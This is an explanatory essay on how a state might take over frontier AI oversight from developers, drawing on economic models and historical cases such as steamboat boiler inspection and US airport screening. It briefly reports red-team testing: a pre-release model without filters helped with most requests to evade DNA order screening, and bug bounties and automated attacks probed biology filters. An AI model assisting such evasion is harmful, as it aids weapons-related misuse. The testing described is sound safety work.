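# State takeover of AI oversight: the powers and capacity a government needs

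## What would a government take over from AI developers?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is an example. Someone has to find out what such a model can do, decide whether to release it, and monitor how people use it after release. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, currently does most of this work. Governments write some of the rules and run some tests, but the developer designs most of the tests, interprets the results and acts on them.

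Some developers want governments or other outsiders to do more of this. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), argued that the federal government should "lead the testing and evaluation of the most advanced systems". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise prefers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that third parties determine whether a developer's case for the safety of its systems is good enough. Both companies have a stake in the outcome. Lehane also uses his essay to argue against a patchwork of state laws, and Anthropic worries about rivals that take fewer precautions than it does.

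### How developers oversee their own models

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, while software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The chips and data centres are usually called compute, and engineers often measure its use in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. The developer knows how much compute it is using and for what, while outsiders mostly have to estimate this or rely on what the developer tells them.

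The developer then tests the model for the dangers listed in its safety framework, a company document that also sets out the level of capability at which the developer will add safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. It defines three tiers of capability for most of these. In biology, a tier 2 model can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known threat. A tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole laboratory process through connected equipment with no human involved.

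OpenAI's staff test the model against these tiers before release. They start with automated evaluations, after deciding what score would suggest that the model has reached a new tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so the staff then gather slower evidence, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke the dangerous behaviour. The company treats any single measurement as a lower bound, because better prompting or tools may later draw more out of the model. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. It publishes a record of the testing in a system card. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biology, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to improve AI.

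Developers also make the release decision internally. At OpenAI, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and if the company finds a model's remaining risk unacceptable, it holds the model back until it has added safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees share in governing the company. The board and the trust have to approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that the model adds little to the risk already posed by other companies' models. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted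 for readers to judge its conclusion.

After releasing a model, OpenAI monitors it using classifiers (programs that scan for signs of misuse), human reviewers and investigators. When something goes wrong, a company team finds the cause, contains the damage and determines whether any law requires the company to tell the authorities. Monitoring also covers use inside the company, where a model can do harm before the public sees it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review process for models that only staff will use and describes at length how the company monitors that use.

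All of this rests on documents that the companies can rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes one revision. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with narrower promises about what it expects to achieve alone, and recommendations for the whole industry that it does not commit to following itself. It argues that when one careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model. OpenAI had moved in the same direction a year earlier, when it said it would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one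 (Fortune, 2025).

Developers sometimes slow down despite competition. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. He also proposed legislation on testing, auditing and the pace of development. For now, though, the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it.

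### Three functions and two kinds of capacity

A government that wanted to take over some of this work could choose from three oversight functions. Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. Licensing means that nobody may train, release or export a model without official permission. If companies wait for a government's approval even though no rule requires it, this is called de facto licensing. Compute monitoring means tracking the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models.

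The United States briefly had a simple form of compute monitoring. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to notify the government of plans to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Here, a takeover means the full or partial transfer of one of these functions from developers, or bodies they control, to the state. Whether it works depends on two capacities that are easy to confuse.

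Monitoring capacity is the state's ability to find out for itself what developers and their models are doing. The state has some of this capacity if a government virologist can put unpublished questions to an unreleased model and mark the answers. Replacement-control capacity is the ability to perform a safety control, at adequate quality, once the developer no longer performs it or has lost the state's trust. The state would have this capacity for a company's filter against weapons-related requests if a government team had an equally good filter ready to run when the company's failed. A state can have monitoring capacity without replacement-control capacity, since the virologist might discover that the filter lets some of these requests through but not know how to build another.

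### Five degrees of state involvement

How far a state goes can vary a great deal.

| Degree | What the state does | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Reads what the developer discloses | All testing, the release decision, the safeguards |
| Verifying the developer's tests | Checks methods and data, repeats some tests | Designing and running the tests, the release decision, the safeguards |
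| Running its own tests | Designs and runs evaluations of the model | The release decision, the safeguards, any tests of its own |
| Deciding on release | Permits, delays or refuses release | Building and running the safeguards |
| Operating the safety control | Runs the safeguard on the live model | Training and selling the model |

A state need not pass through these stages in order. A legislature could give an agency the power to block a release while the agency still relied entirely on the company's own results. A test of whether a model knows enough practical virology to help someone make a pathogen illustrates how the demands grow.

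To receive reports, the state needs a law or an agreement that requires them and an official who can understand them. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty". An official who reads this learns Anthropic's conclusion and how sure it is, but cannot tell whether a different test would have produced a different result. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that even Executive Order 14110, which required companies to share their red-teaming results, did not prescribe particular evaluations. The government would have received results only from the tests that companies chose to run.

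To verify a developer's test results, a government would need the test questions, the scoring rules, the model's raw answers and the same version of the model, along with biologists who know how such tests can mislead. Companies do not always publish this material. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) notes that one of OpenAI's exploratory tests, Bio-Probe, draws on 21 experimental results from seven academics that are not yet public. Secrecy helps keep the answers out of the model's training data, but nobody else can repeat the test unless OpenAI shares them. Outsiders can still find gaps in the testing from what companies publish. Reviewers writing for MCNAIR examined Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1 and found that the newest automated test they knew of for the expert-level threshold dated from May 2026. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties.

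The work of SecureBio, a private evaluator, is a fair guide to what a state would need to run its own test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the group access on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before release. This included an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. Testers want such a version because they can learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is a set of hard questions about research and laboratory work. A version without the company's filters scored about 61% on it, excluding questions it refused, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. A government would need its own questions, experts to sit the test for comparison, and early access to versions that no customer can get.

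At least one state body already works this way in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, had GPT-6.2 Astra try to break into a company network built for the test, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI has also tested for other things, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on an earlier model, includes sections on some of those results. In both cases OpenAI kept the power to decide whether to release the model.

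Deciding whether a model is fit for release can be difficult, as SecureBio's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra illustrate. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio asked the model for help in evading that screening. With OpenAI's filters switched off, the first version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. With the filters on, it refused every one. SecureBio's view was that the model's own refusals still matter, because users may find ways round a filter and the company may lift it for trusted customers. One could argue instead that the filters were enough, because the public would only use the filtered version. OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters, and released the model four days after SecureBio's final report. A licensing authority would have had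 to make the decision within days, and would have needed the legal power to refuse and a stated level of acceptable risk to judge by.

Operating the safety control is a different kind of job because it has no end date. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, on the grounds that sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A state that ran this filter would have to decide what counts as dangerous, apply that decision to live requests on the company's servers, clear genuine researchers for access, and keep looking for holes, which is considerable work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* mentions hundreds of participants in a bug bounty programme, which pays people who find ways past the filters. It also mentions an automated attack system that the company built and compared with the bounties it ran on its biological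 weapons filters between April and September 2026.

### Takeover, regulation and nationalisation

Most frontier AI law so far leaves testing to the developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that under all nine, a developer must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of its models and reduce them. US bills usually determine which companies are covered by how much compute they use in training, often combined with a cost or revenue threshold. The European Union sets a lower compute threshold and can also designate smaller models. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. The document is legally required, but OpenAI set the tiers in it and the tests behind them.

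Legislators have hesitated to go further. Draft bills in California and New York required third-party evaluation, but the final laws do not. Illinois kept the requirement, which brings in private verifiers, but the state itself still relies on reading reports. CSIS also found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York repeats the shutdown provision of California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The US government tests models before release through CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026), a Commerce Department centre that has agreements with five developers, but Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 left pre-release access voluntary.

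Receiving reports is ordinary regulation, and verification is a borderline case between regulation and takeover. A partial takeover begins when the state produces its own evidence about a model and that evidence affects decisions about it. For licensing, the transfer is complete when the developer can no longer decide alone to release a model.

Nationalisation would give the government the company itself, or control over its research. Hastings-Woodhouse examines an extreme form of state control, a single US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. The government might not need to buy out any companies to do this. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials, and a president might use it to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier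 model. It is disputed whether the government could do this in practice, especially without the support of Congress or the courts.

A government that did this would become the developer, and would still need someone to oversee it. Hastings-Woodhouse's design for the project includes a board with binding authority over the training of new models, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. If a government took over only oversight, the company would keep its owners, staff and revenue. Operating the safety control comes closest to taking over development, since officials would be running part of a commercial product, but the company would still train and sell the model.

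## Why does the result depend on what the state can do itself?

Developers have commercial reasons to test too little and release too early. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that anyone who proposes licensing or auditing by the state must still explain why the state is more capable than the companies, because developers' poor incentives do not show that a government would oversee their models better. An agency that has only just begun hiring testers may find fewer problems than even a careless developer does, however conscientious its staff are. Economists and political scientists have studied versions of this problem for decades, mostly in relation to prisons, taxes and pollution.

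### Competence and control

Governments often rely on other bodies, called intermediaries, to carry out their policies. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl call the trade-off this creates the governor's dilemma. A government wants an intermediary that is both competent and easy to control, but a competent intermediary is harder to control because it knows things the government does not and cannot easily be replaced. If the government picks a less competent intermediary, or restricts a competent one with detailed instructions, it loses some of that competence.

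Frontier developers are very competent intermediaries. SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological safeguards only because OpenAI supplied that version. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) hypothesizes that, in general, the more technologically complex a policy area is, the less a government can control the body it has delegated the work to. The remedies it lists include constant inspection, procedural rules, the use of several agents and the threat of new legislation. Most of these need officials who can tell good work from bad.

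A government that takes over the testing still faces the dilemma, because a state testing agency is also an intermediary. Ministers may find the agency easier to control than OpenAI, but that helps little if the agency's staff cannot do the tests.

### When a government should do the work itself

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service with its own employees and when it should pay a contractor. They start from the fact that no contract can specify everything that matters about quality. In their model, the manager of a service can put effort into improving quality or into cutting costs, which also lowers quality in ways the contract does not forbid.

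A contractor can cut costs without approval, so it keeps the whole saving and ignores any damage the cuts do. To get paid for an improvement, it has to bargain with the government, and the two split the gain equally. A public employee needs approval for either kind of change, so the two sides take the damage from a cost cut into account when they bargain. But the employee gets at most half of the net gain, and less if the government could carry out the idea with somebody else.

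In an invented example, a cost cut saves $10 million, does $9 million of damage and takes $2 million of effort to work out, so society loses $1 million. The contractor gains $8 million after the effort and makes the cut, while the employee would get at most $500,000 for the effort and does not make it. Now suppose an improvement is worth $8 million and takes $3 million of effort. The contractor gets $4 million and makes the improvement. If the government could realise half the benefit without the employee, the employee would get only $2 million and would not make the improvement, although society would have gained $5 million.

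Hart and colleagues conclude that the state should do the work itself when hidden cost-cutting does great damage and either improvements matter little or public employees have nearly as much reason to make them as contractors do. They think prisons fit this description reasonably well. They favour private weapons makers because innovation matters a great deal in weapons and a government can write performance requirements into the contract.

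Hart and colleagues also note that any regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract, so the argument extends to a developer that tests its own models under public rules. A developer can save time and money by running fewer or easier tests, and a rule that only requires "an evaluation" does not stop it, which favours testing by the state. But tests go out of date within months, so somebody has to keep inventing new ones. That favours private testers unless the state can hire inventive people and reward them. The closest case in the paper is probably hospitals, where both the damage from cost-cutting and the gains from innovation are large, and Hart and colleagues leave the question open.

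A developer's incentives may be worse than those of the contractor in Hart and colleagues' model, since no government pays the developer for a better test. Its incentives to improve the test have to come from customers, investors or its own wish to avoid a disaster. However, the model favors the state by assuming that the same manager, with the same abilities, runs the service whether the state provides it or contracts it out. It therefore doesn't cover a state that has no one able to do the job.

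### Replacement and parallel running: a worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer finds 80% of the dangerous faults in its models and acts on 60% of those. It therefore acts on 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of all dangerous faults. A new state tester finds and acts on 35% of them in its first year and 60% in its third, once it has hired people and they have learned the work.

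The share of faults dealt with falls from 48% to 35% if the state replaces the developer in year one, but rises to 60% if it waits until year three.

The state could instead start with parallel running, in which the developer and the state both perform the check. A fault then survives only if both fail to remove it. The developer leaves 52% of faults and the state leaves 65%, so if their failures are independent, 0.52 × 0.65 = 34% survive and 66% are removed. However, the developer may relax once the state is also checking. If it halves its effort and removes only 24% of faults, the combined share removed drops to 1 − 0.76 × 0.65 = 51%.

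| Who does the check | Year one | Year three |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 48% | 48% |
| State alone | 35% | 60% |
| Both, with independent failures | 66% | 79% |
| Both, with the developer at half effort | 51% | 70% |

The public is paying for a second tester that raises the total by only three percentage points, from 48% to 51%. If the developer's own share fell below 20% in year one, the total would drop below 48%, and adding the state tester would make the models less safe.

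Another option may require less of the state. This developer's main weakness is that it ignores 40% of the faults it finds. A state that could see the developer's results and force it to fix every fault it found would reach 80% without running any tests itself, which is better than even parallel running in year three. This would require monitoring capacity and legal power, but hardly any testing capacity. It would not work on a developer that avoids looking for faults, or that stops looking because each discovery now costs it money. Before a government decides what to take over, it should therefore find out whether the developer is failing to find faults or failing to fix them.

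The calculation for parallel running depends heavily on how independent the two testers are. Two testers often miss the same things, particularly if the state recruits from the developer and uses similar tests. If in year one the state deals only with faults that the developer would have dealt with anyway, the total stays at 48%, or falls to 35% if the developer halves its effort. If the two never deal with the same fault, the total is 83%. A state tester that looks in different places can therefore add far more than one that has the same success rate but copies the developer's methods.

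These rates are also hard to know, because nobody has a full list of the dangerous faults in a model. Ecologists have a similar problem counting the fish in a lake, so they catch fish twice and see how many turn up both times. Suppose the developer finds 80 faults, the state finds 40, and 32 are on both lists. The developer has found 32 of the 40 faults the state found, or 80%, which suggests that its 80 faults are about 80% of the total and that there are about 100. This only works if the searches are independent. If all 40 of the state's faults were on the developer's list, the same method would give a total of 80, and the developer would seem to have found everything. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither tester knows how to look for, and it treats all faults as equal, when one that helps somebody build a weapon may matter more than all the others.

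Finally, the state has to act on what it finds. A tester that finds 70% of faults and acts on half of them deals with only 35% of all faults, so the figure for year one could equally result from an excellent laboratory whose managers are reluctant to act. Hart and colleagues discuss a privately run immigration detention centre in New Jersey, where the contractor, Esmor, told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials working there. One officer complained about the centre several months before a riot there, and Esmor encouraged the agency to reassign that officer. The agency did not fully use the means it had to enforce the contract.

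### Building capacity before it is needed

In the example the state needs two years to overtake the developer, so it has to start before it knows whether it will have to replace anyone. Besley and Persson (2009) model this kind of decision in *The Origins of State Capacity*. Two groups compete for power over two periods. In the first period the government can pay to expand its legal capacity (courts and registries that protect property) and its fiscal capacity (the administration that collects taxes). In the second, whoever governs can protect property and raise taxes only up to the limits set by that earlier investment. A government that discovers mid-war that it needs more revenue cannot get it just by decreeing a higher tax rate, because people would move their income out of its reach.

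A government has to invest in its capacity without knowing how badly the country will need public goods such as defence, or who will be in power later. Besley and Persson find that governments invest more when they expect a greater need for goods that benefit everyone, and when politics is stable. In an unstable country where rulers favour their own side, neither side may want to build fiscal capacity, because each fears that the other will use it against them.

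A government deciding whether to fund AI testers faces similar uncertainty about future danger and future governments. It would also have to maintain the capacity it builds, whereas capacity in Besley and Persson's model never wears out. A team that could test the models of 2024 would need new tests, new equipment and probably some new people to test those of 2026, so the state would have to keep paying even in years when nothing goes wrong.

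Delay can also make oversight a bigger task. *The Closing Window* (2026), on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI by the time they want to, notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Once copies of the model have spread, a state that started late could have far more places to watch.

Besley and Persson assume that the government itself never seizes anyone's property, and they acknowledge that a fuller theory would include safeguards against this. Leaving out these safeguards matters for AI too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) treats building regulatory capacity as necessary, but warns that a government able to monitor and control the use of AI in detail could abuse people's rights.

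### What makes a threat of takeover credible

Capacity can be worth having even if the state never uses it, because developers may behave better when they know it is there. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy". Private bodies regulate themselves because they expect the government to step in if they do not. Héritier and Lehmkuhl stress that firms consider how likely legislators are to carry out such a threat, and in what form.

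Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in Europe's paper and PVC industries. They found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. Once the firms had avoided legislation, though, the threat was weak, and the two industries performed differently because their market incentives differed. A threat of legislation may therefore be strong enough to make firms promise to regulate themselves but too weak to make them do it.

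A simple condition shows how strong the threat has to be. Let c be what it costs a developer to oversee itself properly, L its loss if the state steps in, and q the chance that the state detects a failure and steps in. A developer that cares only about money will regulate itself when

c ≤ q × L.

If c is $50 million and L is $1 billion, q must be at least 5%. Below that, neglect is the better bet.

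To make q high, the state has to notice failures and then act on them. If it notices 25% of failures and steps in after 20% of those, q is exactly 5%. Now suppose the state has no team that could run the developer's safety filter. Officials will hesitate to take the filter away from the developer, and they may step in after only 4% of the failures they notice. Then q is 1%, the developer's expected loss is $10 million, and it comes out $40 million ahead by neglecting its duties. The state's inspectors are as good as before, but without a replacement team their work does much less to deter neglect. Because q is the product of the two chances, improving either one raises q more when the other is high.

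If q is 1% and the state relies on raising the penalty alone, L would have to be $5 billion. Some developers could not pay that much, and officials might be even more reluctant to impose it, which would lower q further.

The condition also assumes that the state leaves careful developers alone. If the state wrongly intervenes against a careful developer with probability f, the condition becomes c ≤ (q − f) × L. With f at 2%, q must be at least 7%. If the state cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it punishes both equally often, and no penalty, however large, gives developers a reason to be careful.

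A threat of legislation is less effective against several developers than against one. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found in a model of pollution control that a higher chance of legislation generally makes a firm agree to clean up more. With several firms, free-riding can make an agreement less likely, since each can hope that the others will do enough to prevent legislation. Suijs et al. (2019) modelled firms that disclose information to avoid regulation, and found that they mostly disclose just enough to deter it. In many cases, they can deter it only if some firms disclose more than others, which gives each firm a reason to leave the extra disclosure to its rivals.

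Developers can also influence q. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a firm that first decides how much pollution to cut on its own. A regulator then tries to negotiate a voluntary agreement, and if that fails, it asks the legislature for a binding rule. The regulator can raise the chance of success by working harder on the case, but it stops when the added chance no longer justifies the extra effort. The more the firm has already done, the less a law would add, and the less effort the regulator will make to get one. The firm can therefore cut a moderate amount early, which weakens the threat of a law and lets it negotiate a milder agreement than it would otherwise have got.

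Fleckinger and Glachant find that this early self-regulation leaves society worse off when a voluntary agreement follows, and better off when the regulator can only legislate. They point out that an earlier model by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, in which the regulator tries legislation first and subsidises the voluntary agreement, gives the opposite result. Still, the order of events in their own model resembles that in the United States, where CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with developers and Congress could still make testing compulsory.

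The same reasoning applies to a threat to step in. Suppose the state's costs rise with the square of q, and it would choose a q of 8% if developers did nothing. If developers voluntarily deliver half the benefit of the state stepping in, the state will lower q to 4%, below the 5% needed in the earlier example. A state that already has trained testers and a working filter can step in at lower cost. If that halves its costs, q returns to 8%.

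## What happened when governments replaced private inspectors with their own?

The US government took over inspecting steamboat boilers in 1852 and screening airline passengers in 2002. The British government took over building control for high-rise homes in England in 2023. Before each takeover, businesses could choose or hire the people who checked them. In these three cases public officials took over the checking itself, whereas private bodies kept much of that work in aircraft certification, company auditing and the electricity grid.

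The results varied widely. Boiler explosions fell sharply within a year. Airport screeners seem to have missed weapons about as often as before. Developers in England waited most of a year for decisions that were legally due within 12 weeks. The order in which the law, the staff and the technical knowledge arrived partly explains these differences.

### Steamboat boilers

Boilers on early American steamboats sometimes burst and killed people, and at first the owners alone decided whether a boiler was safe. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John G. Burke argued that Americans distrusted government interference in private business, but that the deaths and scientists' evidence about their causes gradually overcame this distrust.

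Scientists began studying boiler explosions well before Congress legislated. In 1830 an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia that promoted applied science, to find out why boilers burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments, which ran from 1831 to 1836 and included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that the more water they injected into an overheated boiler, the further the pressure fell, which contradicted another popular theory, that fresh water entering such a boiler flashed into high-pressure steam. Their experiments also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in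 pressure.

The Institute published the report in its own journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew about it. The report influenced Congress, which passed the first steamboat safety law in 1838, but that law created no agency. An owner asked a federal judge to appoint a competent inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars for each yearly hull inspection and each six-monthly boiler inspection. Congress did not define a competent inspector or a safe boiler. A House committee had proposed in 1832 that inspectors test boilers under pressure, but Congress left this out of the 1838 Act, and even a careful inspection was close to useless without such a test.

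Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, explains what went wrong, drawing on a report that the Commissioner of Patents sent to the Senate in 1848. The judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people who wanted to be inspectors. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and engines, so a captain with a bad boiler could look for an inspector who knew only about hulls. Boats passed through several districts, so captains could choose the most lenient one, and inspectors competed for fees. The Act also threatened negligent crews with manslaughter charges, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine. Six of the nine people convicted later had some or all of their penalty remitted. One of the few technical rules, which required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, may even have caused explosions.

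Congress tried again in August 1852 with an Act that provided for 59 inspectors (US Congress, 1852). The president would appoint nine supervising inspectors, and each of 25 districts would have two local inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers. Local salaries ranged from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans, and the whole payroll came to about $56,000. Owners still paid for inspections, but the money went to the government.

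The Act also required inspectors to test high-pressure boilers by filling them with cold water and pumping them up to one and a half times their working pressure, for example to 165 pounds per square inch for a boiler that would run at 110. A boat that failed could not legally carry passengers. The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke those licences.

The new system took effect on 1 January 1853 on the western rivers and on 1 March in most other places. The government had only four to six months to prepare, but it was more or less ready. The Senate confirmed seven of the supervising inspectors within a week of the Act. They first met on 27 October, and in a few days they had divided the country into districts and adopted the forms and the first rules. They also told the Treasury which type of test pump to buy, and within two days the Navy had agreed to make it.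 They worked this fast because they knew the trade. Their first president, John Shallcross, was a steamboat captain who had inspected hulls for insurers in Memphis. Another, Benjamin Crawford, was a steam engineer who had petitioned Congress to pass the law.

According to Mashaw, the inspectors wrote in their first annual report that yearly explosions had fallen to a fifth of their earlier level and yearly deaths had fallen by 75%. They declined to say whether the law or good luck had caused the drop. Langlois and colleagues investigated this more carefully, using the number of explosions on the western rivers and the distance that passengers and crew travelled. These are the averages of their yearly rates.

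| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838, before federal inspection | 19.5 | 208 |
| 1839–1852, inspectors on fees from owners | 9.3 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, inspectors on government salaries | 2.3 | 28 |

Steamboats were getting safer regardless of the two laws, as craftsmen improved boilers and owners installed pumps that kept the boilers supplied with water at the dock. After allowing for this trend, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act, although the averages above suggest that both laws worked. They did find an effect from the 1852 Act, with a main estimate of about 65% fewer explosions than they would otherwise have expected.

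They also projected the earlier trend forward. Without the 1852 Act, they would have expected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, but the actual rate was 2.2. By 1860 the gap was much smaller, with 3.7 expected and 2.2 actual. Langlois and colleagues suspect that the government's research may have improved safety more than its regulation did. These data make that hard to judge, because the better pumps, better gauges and a widely read summary of the Franklin Institute's findings all appeared within a few years of the Act.

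In this case the knowledge came first. A law followed, but without competent inspectors, and it had no measurable effect. Explosions fell faster than the trend only once the government had the knowledge, the legal power and the competent inspectors.

The new service had its own failures. Pay in some ports was too low to keep competent people, and Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* (1853) complained that the inspectors in New York were not strict enough. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury also backed the Evans safety guard, which used a metal alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn of an overheated boiler. By 1855 the Treasury had installed the guard on hundreds of boats, although it apparently did not work well. The engineers who ran the boilers called it a "humbug" and had forced it out by the early 1860s.

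Reform was slow. In 1853 the inspectors asked Congress to extend the 1852 Act to ferries, tugs and freight boats, which were exempt, and in 1860 they were still complaining that Congress had not acted on their proposals. A law of 1871 provided for ten supervising inspectors. It paid them $3,000 a year, twice the original salary, according to *Title 52 Steam Vessels*.

### Airport screening

Before September 2001, US airlines and airport operators hired private companies to screen passengers and baggage. On 11 September, 19 hijackers passed through these companies' checkpoints and seized four aircraft. Nobody could tell from the attacks whether government employees would have stopped the hijackers, but in November Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which required a new agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), to replace the contractors' screeners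 with federal employees within about a year.

The TSA met its deadlines of 19 November 2002 for screening passengers and 31 December for screening baggage. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Screener Background Checks*, the agency went through about 1.7 million applications and hired 55,600 people between February and December. Reports soon emerged that it had not finished background checks on some of the new hires.

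It also cost far more than planned. The TSA had nobody to do the recruiting, so it hired a contractor, NCS Pearson, with a ceiling of $104 million. The final price was $741 million, or about $13,300 per screener. Fox News' *Report TSA recruiting marked by uncontrolled spending* summarises the inspector general's explanation. Pearson had planned to use its own offices, but the TSA, without analysing the cost, told it to set up about 150 temporary assessment centres. The TSA also kept changing the schedule and underestimated how many applicants would fail. Pearson eventually assessed 129,000 candidates, more than nine times the original estimate, in less than half the planned time. "There was no blueprint for this", its president said in Washington Technology's *TSA faces $3 billion funding shortfall* (2003).

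In its hurry to take screening away from contractors, the government had come to depend on another contractor, Pearson, which the TSA could not supervise properly either. Government Executive's *Management flaws cited for cost hikes on screener hiring contract* (2006) describes an inspector general's report which concluded that the new agency lacked the staff and systems to plan and manage contracts. Federal auditors objected to $298 million of Pearson's expenses. But the DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Management Controls Over the Screener Recruitment Program* (2005) notes that the auditors got too little information from Pearson and the TSA to give an opinion on the costs as a whole.

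Manufacturers also could not build enough baggage scanners in time, so the TSA hired twice as many screeners as it had first planned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airport Security Agency Is Accused of Waste*. By December 2002 the agency had about 70,000 employees. Congress had expected a new passenger fee to help pay for this, but Stefani (2002) testified in July 2002 that the fee would raise about $900 million in a year for which the agency had requested $6.8 billion.

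It is unclear whether the new screeners were better at finding weapons. NBC News' *Rush to secure homeland led to waste, abuse* reported in about 2005 that the new screeners missed weapons at roughly the same rate as screeners had around the time of the attacks. The government keeps the detailed results of its covert tests secret, so outsiders cannot check this or learn which kinds of weapons got through.

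There is better evidence on whether it matters who employs the screeners, because Congress kept private companies at a few airports. Four companies ran the screening at five airports in a two-year pilot, and since 2004 other airports have been able to apply to use contractors under TSA supervision. In *Screening Partnership Program* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared results from 2009 to 2011 at 16 airports with private screeners to the averages for airports of the same category.

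GAO used four measures of screeners' performance. In the first, software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags and records how many the screener spots. Private screeners were above average on this measure about half the time. They were above average more often than not in the annual tests that screeners must pass to keep their jobs. At most of the six airports with data, they did worse when undercover evaluators assessed how they instructed and treated passengers. The results of the fourth measure, in which undercover staff tried to get weapons through, are classified.

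GAO concluded that the type of employer could not fully explain the differences. For example, an airport near a tourist destination gets more people who rarely fly and don't know what they can bring, which makes the screeners' work harder. The two groups were also alike in most of the ways that matter, because private screeners follow the TSA's procedures, meet its training standards, and must receive at least the same pay and benefits as federal ones. These rules forbid the most obvious kinds of cost-cutting that worried Hart and colleagues, but they also leave the contractor little room to improve anything. We can therefore learn little from GAO's comparison about the system before 2001, when airlines had an interest in keeping screening cheap.

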